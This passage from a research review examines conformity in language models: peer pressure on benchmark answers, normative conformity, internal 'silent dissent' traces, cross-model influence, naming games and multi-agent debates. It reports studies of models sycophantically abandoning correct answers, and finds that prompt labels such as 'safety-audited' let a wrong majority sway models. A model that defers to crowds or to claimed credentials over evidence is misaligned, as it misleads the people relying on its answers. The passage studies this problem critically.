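The correlation was much stronger (−0.92) when they compared the 57 subjects in MMLU instead of the models. Zhu and colleagues had already found a correlation of −0.78 between subjects for a single model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Models yield more on hard subjects, but this does little to explain why models differ, because the most and least resistant models answered questions on the same 57 subjects.

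For each model, Soffer and colleagues ranked their nine tasks by how badly the other eleven models did on them. The typical model conformed more on harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48 (p = 0.002). Across the 12 models, more accurate ones tended to conform less, but that rank correlation, −0.45, was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). With so few models, its 95% interval runs from roughly −0.8 to +0.2, which is compatible both with no relation and with the −0.64 that Hussain and Nielbo found.

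Hussain and Nielbo argue that a model's resistance to peer pressure depends on whether it can check an answer for itself. Their figures only partly support this. They sorted the MMLU subjects into 20 whose answers one can usually work out, such as mathematics, and 37 that depend on recall. When the models had to answer immediately, they kept 70.7% of their correct answers on the first group and 76.3% on the second. The first group was also harder (66.0% accuracy against 79.2%), so accuracy predicted resistance better than checkability did, at least when the models couldn't reason before answering.

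More accurate models were also somewhat harder to correct. Accuracy and Receptivity had a correlation of −0.42 on MMLU and −0.32 on GPQA. More accurate models seem to favour their own answers more strongly, because if they were only better at judging their peers, they should have resisted wrong majorities and still accepted right ones. The relation is weak, though, and on GPQA it could easily be chance.

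### Making the task harder

A correlation between difficulty and conformity could have other causes, such as unusual wording in the harder subjects. In *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents*, Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) avoided this problem by setting the difficulty themselves. They showed 12 open-weight vision models a coloured square and asked which of two other squares matched it. They made the task harder by making the wrong colour closer to the right one. They used only images on which a model, answering alone, put all its probability on the correct square. The prompt then listed up to ten participants who had chosen the wrong square.

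Conformity rose steadily as the colours became more alike. In Qwen2.5-VL-32B, the rank correlation between difficulty and conformity across sets of images was 0.97. This is good experimental evidence that difficulty causes conformity, even on questions that a model always gets right on its own.

The models' confidence, by contrast, had no consistent effect (p = 0.46). Zhu and colleagues found that models had been less confident beforehand on questions where they later conformed. The two results may not conflict, because Bellina and colleagues had already discarded every image on which a model was uncertain. They also measured confidence by the raw score of the correct option, whereas a model's certainty depends on the gap between the two options' scores.

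Bellina and colleagues conclude that better performance does not protect a model from social influence, but their main analysis can't show whether this is true. They rescaled each model's figures to run from its own minimum to its own maximum before pooling the results, which removes the differences between models.

Uncertainty can also come from unreliable evidence. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, gave nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, one private clue and the opinions of up to three advisers. The prompt gave the same accuracy rate for the clue and each adviser. A perfect reasoner would give every source a weight of 1. In a medical scenario where sources were right 67% of the time, and an investment scenario where they were right 70% of the time, the models gave every source a weight below 1. In a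 legal scenario where sources were right 55% of the time, they gave the private clue a weight of 0.81 and each adviser about 1.55.

Zhong and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards something like normative influence when uncertainty is high. The shift is smaller than it looks from the weights. An adviser who is right 55% of the time gives very little information, and a weight of 1.55 means treating that adviser as right about 58% of the time. Where the evidence justified 65% confidence, the models stated 68% on average. The legal setting may also have caused the difference, since each scenario had its own level of reliability.

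They also report that the pattern held for all nine models. But the equation they fitted gave every model the same weights and let the models differ only in a general preference for one of the two verdicts, so it could not have detected a model that relied on its advisers more than the others did.

### Size

Early studies found that larger models were more independent. Soffer and colleagues report that in the BenchForm tests by Weng and colleagues, independence rose from 19.6% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2 to 57.6% for the 72-billion-parameter version. Hussain and Nielbo found no significant correlation between conformity and the number of active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, which in some designs are only a small part of the total. The correlations were +0.01 on MMLU, +0.10 on GPQA and +0.18 on SimpleQA.

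The choice of models probably explains the disagreement. Two versions of Qwen2 share much of their training, and the larger one generally has more knowledge. Hussain and Nielbo's models came from 19 families and were released between 2023 and 2026, so a small recent model could easily have more knowledge than a large old one. The table shows five of their models with similar total sizes.

| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Conformity on MMLU (%) |
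|---|---|---|
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 34 | 1.8 |
| Falcon-H1-34B-Instruct | 34 | 2.6 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 (3 active) | 3.4 |
| Command R | 35 | 56.9 |
| Seed-OSS-36B-Instruct | 36 | 58.5 |

Their sample also had no model with fewer than 14 billion total parameters, whereas Soffer and colleagues found the widest spread among models of 3 to 14 billion. In Bellina and colleagues' visual tests, larger models conformed less on simple tasks but remained vulnerable near the limit of their ability.

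Soffer and colleagues conclude that larger models conform less because they solve more of the tasks. This is plausible, but their data can't confirm it, because size and accuracy were too closely related across their 12 models to separate their effects (rank correlation of 0.95). Neither significantly predicted conformity when the models answered directly (−0.47 for size and −0.45 for accuracy), but both did when the models reasoned first (−0.78 and −0.66). Separating the effects would require models that differ in size but are equally accurate.

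### Training on human approval

Developers usually turn a base model into an instruction-tuned one partly by rewarding replies that people rate highly. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) suggests that this training rewards deference to whatever the prompt contains, and that models may therefore also defer to opinions attributed to a group. If that is the main cause of conformity, the instruction-tuned model should conform more than the base model.

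In the four pairs that Zhu and colleagues tested, the base version conformed more than the instruction-tuned version, by a lot for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 but only a little for Mistral and Qwen2. Llama-3-8B showed a similar difference under pressure from a user. On a set of trivia questions, its base version gave sycophantic answers 63.2% of the time, compared with 25.2% for the instruction-tuned version.

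This counts against the simplest form of the hypothesis, but the comparison may combine two opposing effects. If six participants in a transcript have all answered B, a model is likely to continue with another B even if no one's approval is at stake. Instruction tuning might suppress this copying, while the reward for highly rated replies adds some deference. A better test would compare versions of one model saved before and after each stage of training.

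The hypothesis also implies that models should defer to people more than to other AIs, and the evidence on this conflicts:

- Soffer and colleagues found the most conformity towards peers labelled as AI assistants.
- Bellina and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-32B conformed less to "chatbots" than to unspecified participants, which they think may reflect instruction tuning.
- Zhong and colleagues found that models gave human and AI advisers the same weight.
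- *Who Do LLMs Trust?* found that human experts had more influence than other language models, but the word "expert" may have mattered more than the word "human".

When Soffer and colleagues told a model that it belonged to Group Blue and that the majority giving the wrong answer belonged to Group Green, conformity fell from 13.3% to 4.2%, even though the labels meant nothing. Training to please would not explain this drop either, because it gives a model no reason to agree less with Group Green than with participants who have no label. Soffer and colleagues suspect that models learned this from human writing, in which people often trust insiders and doubt outsiders. This is also a conjecture, because they did not vary the models' training data.

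### Named ballots and performance reviews

Some researchers have looked for social pressure unrelated to finding the right answer. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, asked six models to vote on whether a group should display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt assigned the model a preference and reported that every colleague the model had asked preferred the other fruit. The prompt then included one sentence saying either that the ballot was secret or that everyone would see each person's vote. Neither version of that sentence contains information about the fruit, so any extra switching when votes are visible can't come from better information about the choice.

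When four colleagues disagreed with them, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 and Llama-3.1-70B switched more often if the ballot was named. GPT-5.1 hardly responded to the named ballot, but it switched much more often when also told that the vote would count in its performance review. Llama-3.1-8B didn't respond to any of the changes, even being told that its colleagues had seen the room and noted its colours and lighting.

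The experiment shows that social cues in a prompt can change a model's vote, and that different models respond to different cues. It does not show that a model wants approval. The prompt supplied the meeting, the review and even the model's preference, so the results would be the same if a model were only predicting how an employee in that story would vote. The experiment also tested only one trivial choice. Bito and colleagues ran each condition 120 times, but for at least three of the models they used a setting that removes nearly all randomness, so the repetitions add little evidence.

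Bellina and colleagues ran a broader version with their visual tasks. They used 100 pairs of sentences, with one sentence in each pair saying that the other participants would see the answer and the other saying that they would not. Most of the 12 models conformed more when the answer was public, while a few showed no clear effect or conformed slightly less. This result is less likely to depend on a particular phrase, but the same doubt about motives remains.

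In the policy discussions simulated by YS, much of the conformity remained when agents did not have the goal of fitting in, and some of it may have come from mistaken beliefs about what the others thought. When YS privately asked the agents after the discussion how much of the group opposed the policy, they underestimated the true 80% by 14 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. An agent that wrongly believes it is nearly alone in its opposition might go along with the group because it takes the others' apparent support as evidence in favor of the policy.

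Bito and colleagues also looked for separate mechanisms inside Llama-3.1-70B. They compared how the named-ballot sentence and the sentence about colleagues who had seen the room each changed the model's internal activity. In roughly the first 25 layers, the two changes pointed in different directions. The researchers suggest that normative and informational conformity may have different internal representations, but describe the analysis as ongoing. Two sentences about different things would probably change the activity differently even if the model never conformed.

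### What remains after a model gives in

A model that adopts the majority's answer may still be computing the premise of its old one. Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, tested this on four open-weight models using questions with an unspoken middle step. Their example asks for the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. To answer "Madrid", a model has to get from the church to Spain, a word that nobody in the conversation writes. The test works as follows:

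1. The model answers alone, and the researchers keep only the questions that it gets right.
2. Three scripted peers all give the same wrong answer, such as "Rome", and a moderator asks the model to answer again.
3. Just before the new answer begins, the researchers record the residual stream, the set of numbers that each layer of the model passes to the next.
4. They use a tool called the Jacobian lens to translate these numbers into a ranking of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary.
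5. They check whether the original middle step ("Spain") is among the top 100 tokens, and do the same for an unrelated country as a control.

The lens gives each token a score:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell), \qquad J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_L}{\partial h_\ell}\right]$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, and $h_L$ is the same at the last layer. $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change in $h_\ell$ has on $h_L$, and $W_U$ converts the result into token scores. An older tool, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and so reads every layer as if it were the last.

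The retention score is the share of cases in which the original middle step ranks in the top 100, minus the share in which an unrelated control step does, averaged over layers chosen in advance. A score near 0 means the lens found the original step about as often as the control. The table gives the scores for agents that gave in and the percentage of questions on which each model gave in. For the last two columns, the researchers hid the model's own first answer.

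| Model | Gave in, first answer visible (%) | Retention | Gave in, first answer hidden (%) | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 8 | 0.85 | 89 | 0.43 |
| Gemma-4-E4B-it | 25 | 0.24 | 36 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 39 | 0.22 | 73 | 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 90 | 0.03 | 71 | 0.25 |

When the first answer was visible, three of the four models clearly retained the middle step in at least some of the cases where they gave in. The logit lens detected almost no trace of that step in the same layers, with scores between 0.00 and 0.06.

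Ni and Zou point out that retaining a middle step doesn't show that a model believes it, because the model can work it out again from the question. A low score is even harder to interpret. In a control test, a coordinator told the agents to give a particular wrong answer whatever they believed. Retention fell to 0.25 for Qwen3.5-4B and to 0.04 or less for the others, although nobody had tried to persuade them. Llama's score of 0.03 therefore doesn't show that the majority convinced it. In debates between live copies of Llama, 29 agents that switched from a correct answer to a peer's wrong one had a retention score of 0.20.

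To test whether the middle step still mattered, Ni and Zou took agents that had given in and pushed their internal state towards that step. This brought back the original answer in up to 41% of trials for Qwen3.5-4B and 19% for Qwen3.6-27B, compared with 8% and 9% for a push towards an unrelated middle step. In Gemma and Llama, it had no more effect than the control. They treat these results as exploratory, partly because they picked the best strength of push afterwards.

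Ni and Zou also caution against using retention to explain why some models yield more than others, because they chose the layers by different rules for different models and the prompt formats differed. They gave Llama the peers' answers in the user's message of a chat, while the other three models continued a plain transcript. They then divided each model's retention by its score when peers agreed with it. They report, as an observation rather than a finding, that the most resistant model came out highest and the least resistant lowest, but the two in between were in the wrong order.

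The test used only questions that each model had already answered correctly, both as a whole and at each of the two steps, so simple ignorance can't explain Llama's 90% rate of giving in. How strongly the model had learned the facts may still have mattered, since Llama never gave in on questions about capital cities, only on other kinds, such as which country a person was born in.

The hidden-answer test is the best experimental evidence on why these four models differed. Ni and Zou replaced the model's first answer in the conversation with "(answer submitted)" and left everything else unchanged. Qwen3.5-4B then gave in on 89% of questions, up from 8%, and went from the most resistant of the four models to the least. Nearly all of its resistance had therefore come from seeing its earlier answer. Llama gave in less often with its answer hidden, so seeing an earlier answer does not make every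 model more resistant.

The comparison is exploratory and covers only four models. Still, Qwen3.5-4B would probably have looked people-pleasing in the usual two-step test and resistant in a discussion where it could still see its first answer.

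## Who decides when different models share one system?

Suppose a system asks two models the same yes-or-no questions. Model A is right 70% of the time and model B 80%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 56% of questions (0.7 × 0.8), and both are wrong on 6% (0.3 × 0.2). They disagree on the other 38%. Only B is right on 24% of all questions, and only A is right on 14%.

The pair is right on 56 + 14 = 70% of questions if B always yields, and on 56 + 24 = 80% if A always yields. Either way, it scores what the model that doesn't yield would have scored alone, even if the other model is more accurate. A synchronous debate between GPT-4.1, which rarely revised its verdicts, and a model that revised more often would mostly have ended with GPT-4.1's answer.

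The pair would do better than B alone only if the models yielded more often when wrong than when right. If every disagreement ended with the correct answer, the pair would score 94%.

### Who moves whom

*Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) measured which model changes its answer when two different models disagree. The study used compressed versions of seven open-weight models: Gemma 3 (4B and 27B), Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5 (7B and 72B) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. The models classified texts as positive or negative, classified remarks as sarcastic or literal, and answered yes-or-no common-sense questions. The three datasets held 238,682 texts in total.

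Each model first labelled every text ten times on its own and gave a short explanation each time. The researchers then picked out cases in which two models had given opposite labels. One model, the judge, saw its own earlier label and explanation next to those of the other model, the peer, and decided again. The judge made this second decision ten times per text, and the two models also swapped roles. The influence score is the average rise in the probability that the judge gives the peer's label:

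$$\text{Influence} = p(\text{peer's label after the exchange}) - p(\text{peer's label alone})$$

If a judge called a remark sarcastic in all ten solo attempts, but literal in seven of ten after a peer had called it literal, the shift is 0.7. A score of 1 means the judge always adopts the peer's label. The score covers all disagreements, including those where the judge was initially wrong, so it mixes harmful and helpful conformity.

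The researchers tried every pairing of the developers' largest models. The table gives the influence scores averaged over the three tasks, calculated from the published results.

| Judge | Peer: Gemma-3-27B | Peer: Llama-3.3-70B | Peer: Qwen2.5-72B | Peer: gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
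| gpt-oss-20b | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

The result depended more on which model was judging than on which was persuading. Gemma gave way to every peer, while Qwen and gpt-oss-20b gave way much less. Across models and tasks, the standard deviation of models' average scores was 0.19 when they acted as judges and 0.10 when they acted as peers.

Within a pair, one model usually influences the other more. Averaged over the tasks, gpt-oss-20b, the smallest of the four models, moved each of the other three more than they moved it. Qwen moved Llama and Gemma more than they moved it, and Llama moved Gemma slightly more than Gemma moved Llama. The order changed on the sentiment task, where gpt-oss-20b gave way to Qwen (0.66) more than Qwen gave way to it (0.52).

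A model that yields easily can still be persuasive. Gemma yielded more than any other judge on every task, yet it moved Llama and gpt-oss-20b at least as much as any other outside model did. In a system with several rounds, Gemma might spread an answer it had just adopted, though the experiment stopped after one exchange and did not test this.

The averages combine widely varying scores. Laustsen and colleagues sorted disagreements into seven patterns, based on whether each model had always given the same label and on the direction of the disagreement. They weighted the patterns equally, however rare. When gpt-oss-20b tried to persuade Llama about sarcasm, the score was 0.90 in one pattern, based on 267 texts, and 0.11 in another, based on 7,000. Influence could be much weaker than the table suggests in a system where these disagreements occur at their natural frequency.

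Across the four models and three tasks, judges that were more consistent when answering alone were also more susceptible to peer pressure (rank correlation 0.61, p = 0.036). Gemma, for example, gave about 98% of the sarcasm texts the same label all ten times, yet its average score as a judge on that task was 0.89. This need not contradict the finding that models hold on better to answers they know, because a model can answer consistently without knowing the answer. Gemma gave a single label to 92% of those texts, although the true labels were split roughly in half, so it had a strong default but probably little basis for keeping it under pressure.

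### The judge's own earlier answer

Qwen sometimes favored its label more strongly after a peer contradicted it. Laustsen and colleagues call this backfiring, after the way some people harden their views when challenged. It happened in about 15% of exchanges on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment.

Inertia, the judge's tendency to stick with its earlier answer, is a simpler explanation for backfiring than a reaction to the peer. The measure can detect backfiring only where the judge wavered between labels when alone, and the second prompt shows the judge one of those labels as its earlier answer. When the researchers left that answer out of the prompt in a side experiment on sarcasm, Llama's influence on Qwen rose from 0.13 to 0.76, and Qwen's backfiring almost disappeared. Qwen's influence on Llama stayed at 0.53.

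Qwen dominated the pair when the software copied its previous answer into the next prompt, but yielded more than Llama did when the software left that answer out. The same two models can therefore produce opposite outcomes depending on this design choice. Ni and Zou found a similar reversal in Qwen3.5-4B, so the effect is unlikely to be a quirk of one experiment.

Explanations also affected how much the models influenced each other. When the researchers removed them from both sides, Qwen gave way to Llama much more (0.53, up from 0.13), so its own explanation seems to have helped it resist. They also swapped the answers of Llama and gpt-oss-20b, so that each judge saw the peer's label and explanation as its own and its own as the peer's. Llama's influence score as a judge fell from 0.58 to 0.43, and gpt-oss-20b's rose from 0.11 to 0.39. Both models leaned towards the explanation gpt-oss-20b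 had written, whether it was presented as their own or as the peer's.

Those explanations averaged 23 words, compared with 7 for Llama's, which often gave only a label. They may have been better arguments or merely longer ones. Longer arguments also swayed judges in Ko and colleagues' tests, so a model could win disagreements by writing more.

### Does the larger model win?

Size made little difference in two of the three model families that Laustsen and colleagues tested. Gemma-3-27B moved the 4B version by 0.73 on average, and the 4B version moved it by 0.71. The two Llama models also moved each other about equally. The larger model clearly dominated only in Qwen2.5, where it moved the 7B version by 0.53 and moved only 0.23 itself.

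Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is the Influencer?*, found a consistent advantage for larger models in a task with no right answer. They used a naming game, in which agents have to choose a label for the same unnamed thing:

1. The system has 24 agents, eight on each of three related models, such as Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.
2. Each agent has a memory of the last 20 labels it has heard. At the start, every slot holds the label assigned to its model, a meaningless string such as "fmhja".
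3. The software picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker sees its memory and the three permitted labels, and outputs one.
4. The listener adds that label to its memory and drops the oldest one.
5. The game continues until all agents agree, or for at most 1,440 interactions.

The prompt doesn't include an instruction to agree, and no label is better than another. If the models were equally influential, each one's label should win a third of the time.

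The researchers played 108 games with each of seven sets of models: GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Claude, Gemini, Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Qwen 2.5. In every set, the strongest model's label won most often, followed by the middle model's and then the weakest model's. In the open-weight sets, the strongest model was also the largest. Companies don't publish the sizes of the other models, so the researchers ranked those by benchmark scores. The three Gemini models differed in generation rather than in official size.

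They also ran games with two models, 12 agents each, and a memory of six labels. The stronger model would win half of these games by chance alone.

| Models | Games won by the stronger model (of 48) | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 122B against 35B | 40 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 5 against Claude Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5 against GPT-5 mini | 32 | 0.67 |
| Gemma 4 31B against E4B | 32 | 0.67 |

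A longer memory helped the larger model in the open-weight sets. Qwen2.5-32B beat the 14B version in 56% of games with six memory slots and in 92% with forty. GPT-5's advantage over GPT-5 mini did not grow.

The advantage nearly vanished when the researchers mixed models of similar size from different sets. Gemma 4 31B won 39% of those games, Qwen2.5-32B 36% and Qwen3.5-27B 25%. Minegishi and colleagues conclude that a large gap in size, "i.e., model capability", makes one model dominate. But these models differ in capability despite their similar size. Gemma 4 31B scores 85.2% on MMLU-Pro and Qwen2.5-32B 69.0%, yet they won almost equally often. A builder who mixes models from different developers can't assume that the system will follow the one with the best benchmark scores.

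### Assertion strength

To explain the winners, Minegishi and colleagues borrow the idea of energy from physics. They treat the group as a ball rolling downhill on a landscape with one hollow for each label:

$$E = -\frac{1}{2}\left(w_1\bar{x}_1^2 + w_2\bar{x}_2^2 + w_3\bar{x}_3^2\right)$$

Here $\bar{x}_k$ is the average probability that an agent says label $k$, and $w_k$ is the assertion strength of the model that started with that label. If everyone says label $k$, the energy is $-w_k/2$, so the model with the greatest assertion strength has the deepest hollow. As the group moves downhill, the labels' shares change according to

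$$\frac{d\bar{x}_k}{d\tau} = \bar{x}_k\left(w_k\bar{x}_k - \sum_l w_l\bar{x}_l^2\right)$$

where $\tau$ is time, measured so that one unit roughly replaces an agent's whole memory. When all three labels are equally common, only those with above-average assertion strength gain ground.

Assertion strength describes how a single agent reads its memory. With two labels, one of which fills a share $m$ of the memory, the agent says that label with probability

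$$m + w\,m(1-m)(2m-1)$$

An agent with $w = 0$ outputs each label in proportion to its share of the agent's memory, while one with a large $w$ outputs the majority label more often than that. If 60% of the memory is "fmhja", an agent with $w = 0$ would output "fmhja" 60% of the time, the smallest Gemma 4 model (fitted $w$ of 2.52) 72% of the time, and the largest (3.44) 77% of the time. The largest Gemma's label won 78% of its games.

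An agent that exaggerates the majority in its memory is, in a sense, conforming strongly. It becomes influential because its memory starts out full of its own label, so it repeats itself when it follows the majority. If other agents filled most of its memory with a different label, it would promote that label just as strongly. GPT-4.1 likewise showed both strong inertia and strong conformity in the moral debates.

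The theory fits the games reasonably well but doesn't yet predict them, because Minegishi and colleagues estimated $w$ from the same games it was meant to explain. The estimates correctly ordered the win rates in all nine comparisons within the three open-weight sets, but couldn't separate the large and medium models in the commercial sets. The theory also doesn't account well for the 7 to 9% of open-weight games that the smallest model won, in which the group often moved uphill. Letting each agent's strength support whatever label it was currently saying fixed this problem, but it also made all the hollows equally deep, so the equation no longer predicted a winner.

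A good test would mix models where the smaller one has the greater assertion strength. The smallest Gemma 4 model has a higher fitted $w$ (2.52) than the bigger Qwen3.5-35B-A3B (1.55), so the theory suggests that a system mixing the two should usually adopt the Gemma model's label.

The two studies reach different conclusions about size partly because models in the naming game have only their memory to go on. They can't offer explanations, and a small tendency to repeat the majority can build up over hundreds of interactions. In a single exchange about a real text, the explanation and the judge's earlier answer seem to matter more.

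### One large model against two small ones

A stronger model may also have to persuade a third party while outnumbered. In *An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2025), agents argued for or against proposals such as a universal basic income. After each of three turns, a neutral GPT-4o moderator named the most persuasive debater. The "large" and "small" models were, respectively, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5-turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, and two pairs of Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 14 billion parameters.

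The moderator favoured some positions, including opposition to the death penalty, so each set-up was run in both directions. The table averages the two directions and includes the result expected if the moderator picked a debater at random.

| Debate | Turns won (%) | With random picks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents against one, all on the same model | 62 to 65 for the two | 67 |
| One large model against one small | 67 for the large | 50 |
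| One large model against two small | 62 for the large | 33 |
| Two large models against one small | 79 for the two | 67 |

Choi and colleagues conclude that the moderator conforms both to the majority and to the more intelligent side. The evidence for the majority effect is weak, because a side with two debaters has two chances of being named, and it won no more often than random picks would predict. The evidence that the moderator favors the large model is stronger, because that model won 62% of turns when random picks would have given it only a third.

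But much of the advantage came from one weak model. In one-against-one debates, Qwen2.5-7B beat Qwen2.5-3B in 83% of turns, while the larger model won only 57 to 63% in the other three pairs. The moderator had no earlier answer to give up, so the experiment measures persuasiveness more than conformity.

### Debates that lower accuracy

Persuasion helps a system only if its models tend to adopt the better answer. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared groups of three models before and after a debate. The groups used GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B (version 0.2), all now old. Each model answered alone, then answered again in two more rounds after reading the others' answers and reasoning. The group's answer was the majority vote.

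The questions came from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics problems). Alone, GPT-4o-mini scored 74.8%, 82.6% and 93.2% on them, Llama scored 57.0%, 55.6% and 76.4%, and Mistral scored 41.6%, 34.0% and 34.2%. The table shows the vote's percentage accuracy before and after debate.

| Group | CommonsenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
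| One GPT-4o-mini, two Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| Two Llama, one Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| One Llama, two Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

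Debate lowered accuracy in 15 of these 21 cases. Wynn and colleagues report that models often dropped correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning. They also argue that a weaker model can make a stronger one less accurate. The groups with two Llamas and a Mistral support this, because debate lowered their accuracy about twice as much on each dataset as it did for three Llamas. GPT-4o-mini was less affected, and two copies of it lost at most 2.2 points when they debated with a Mistral.

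Groups of three identical models also lost accuracy in six of nine cases, and their average loss (2.5 points) was slightly larger than that of the mixed groups (2.0 points), so mixing was not the main problem. Many of the individual changes are no larger than the statistical error, because the researchers used only 100 questions per run and repeated each run five times.

After debate, no mixed group beat GPT-4o-mini working alone by more than 1.4 points on any dataset, and most did far worse. When one model is this much better than its partners, a builder would do better to use it alone.

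### Labels that name the model

A system that mixes models may also show its agents which model wrote each answer. Soffer and colleagues tested whether such a label changes conformity. They told each of their 12 Llama, Gemma and Qwen models which family it belonged to. They labelled the seven scripted peers either as members of that family or as GPT models, although no GPT model took part.

When the wrong majority was labelled as their own family, models conformed in 16.4% of trials, compared with 13.3% when it was unlabelled. Ten of the 12 models conformed more, but the overall increase was not significant (p = 0.086). Llama-3.2-3B conformed less under every label, and without it the increase is 4.4 points and significant (p = 0.002). When the wrong majority was labelled GPT, the rate fell to 6.9% (p = 0.007), which is 9.5 points below the own-family rate (p < 0.0001).

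The labels also changed the effect of an ally. In the table, one of the seven peers gives the correct answer, and that peer's label varies.

| Wrong majority | No ally (%) | Ally from the model's family (%) | Ally labelled GPT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own family | 16.4 | 15.5 | 21.6 |
| GPT | 6.9 | 3.2 | 7.1 |

An ally that gave the correct answer made no significant difference when it had the same label as the majority. When the ally was labelled GPT, a model became more likely to follow its own family's wrong answer (p = 0.004). An ally from the model's own family helped it resist a GPT majority (p = 0.009).

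One possible reason is that a label shared by all seven peers doesn't set anyone apart, whereas a label that marks the only dissenter as the only outsider gives the model an easy way to dismiss the disagreement. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, but the pattern is a problem for mixed systems, where the agent that spots a shared mistake may well be the one running on a different model.

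The effect was much smaller when the models reasoned before answering, with conformity at 8.1% with a same-family majority and 4.7% with a GPT majority. Soffer and colleagues describe reasoning as neutralizing the effect because neither rate differs significantly from the 6.7% rate without labels. But the two rates differ significantly from each other (p = 0.002), so some favouritism remained. An ally labelled GPT no longer increased conformity.

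Labels that claim reliability had an even stronger influence. When Soffer and colleagues described the wrong majority as safety-aligned or safety-audited, and told the models nothing about themselves, conformity rose to 19.6%. It fell to 6.2% when the peers were described as lacking this status. Conformity was highest, at 35.8%, when the model and the wrong majority both had the status and the one correct peer did not. *Who Do LLMs Trust?* found that models gave extra weight to human experts, which may be a similar effect. Anyone who can write such a description into a prompt can therefore gain influence without offering a better answer.

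### The case for mixing models

Mixing A and B could improve accuracy because they disagree on 38% of questions. Two copies of B that always gave the same answers would never disagree, so talking could not improve on 80%. Mixing can help only if the models fail on different questions. If A got wrong every question that B did, plus another 10%, they would disagree on just 10% of questions, and even perfect debate could not lift the pair above 80%.

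When three models make different errors, a majority vote can be more accurate than any one of them, even if none persuades another. If each is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. This gain shrinks if the models conform to one another before they vote.

When two models disagree, the system needs a way to settle on an answer. B is right in 24 of every 38 disagreements, or 63%, so the pair beats B alone only if it settles more than 63% of them correctly. That is hard to do if influence depends mainly on inertia, explanation length or labels.

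Minegishi and colleagues cite 2026 work by Pappu and colleagues in which teams of different models beat their strongest member when correct reasoning was easy to recognize. When it was hard to recognize, plausible but wrong reasoning displaced it. The debates run by Wynn and colleagues loosely fit this pattern. Mixed groups improved in four of seven cases on GSM8K, where a reader can check each step of a calculation, but in none on CommonsenseQA, where the choice often depends on a slight difference in meaning.

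Laustsen and colleagues also found that judges ended up more accurate with a different model as their peer than with a copy of themselves. This is weaker evidence for mixing models than it seems. A copy can disagree with its judge only on texts where the model's own answers were inconsistent, so the same-model pairs faced a different and probably harder set of texts. Small judges gained more from large peers than large judges gained from small ones, as one would expect if some of the benefit came from the peer being a better model.

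## What happens when conforming models act in large groups?

Suppose 60 of 100 agents support one option, and any agent that looks at the group picks that option 77% of the time. Each update then tends to enlarge the majority that the next agent sees. If agents picked the option only 58% of the time, the majority would tend to shrink. A modest difference in how single agents respond to a majority can therefore determine whether a large group ever agrees.

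Agreement is useful when agents only need to make the same choice, such as which file format to share, but it does harm when some options are better than others and agents follow the crowd instead of their own judgment. Researchers have studied both cases, almost always with copies of one model.

### Majority force

*AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024) measured how strongly ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families follow a majority. *Science Advances* published the study in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

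All agents in a group used the same model, and each group started evenly split between two meaningless labels. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it the other agents' names and labels, and asked it which label to support. The agent had no memory and was not shown its own current label, so inertia could not affect its choice.

The group's lean, $m$, is the number of agents supporting the first label minus the number supporting the second, divided by the size of the group. For all but one model, the probability that an agent picks the first label closely followed

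$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ is the model's majority force. At $\beta = 0$ the agent picks either option with equal probability, and at very high values it always joins the majority.

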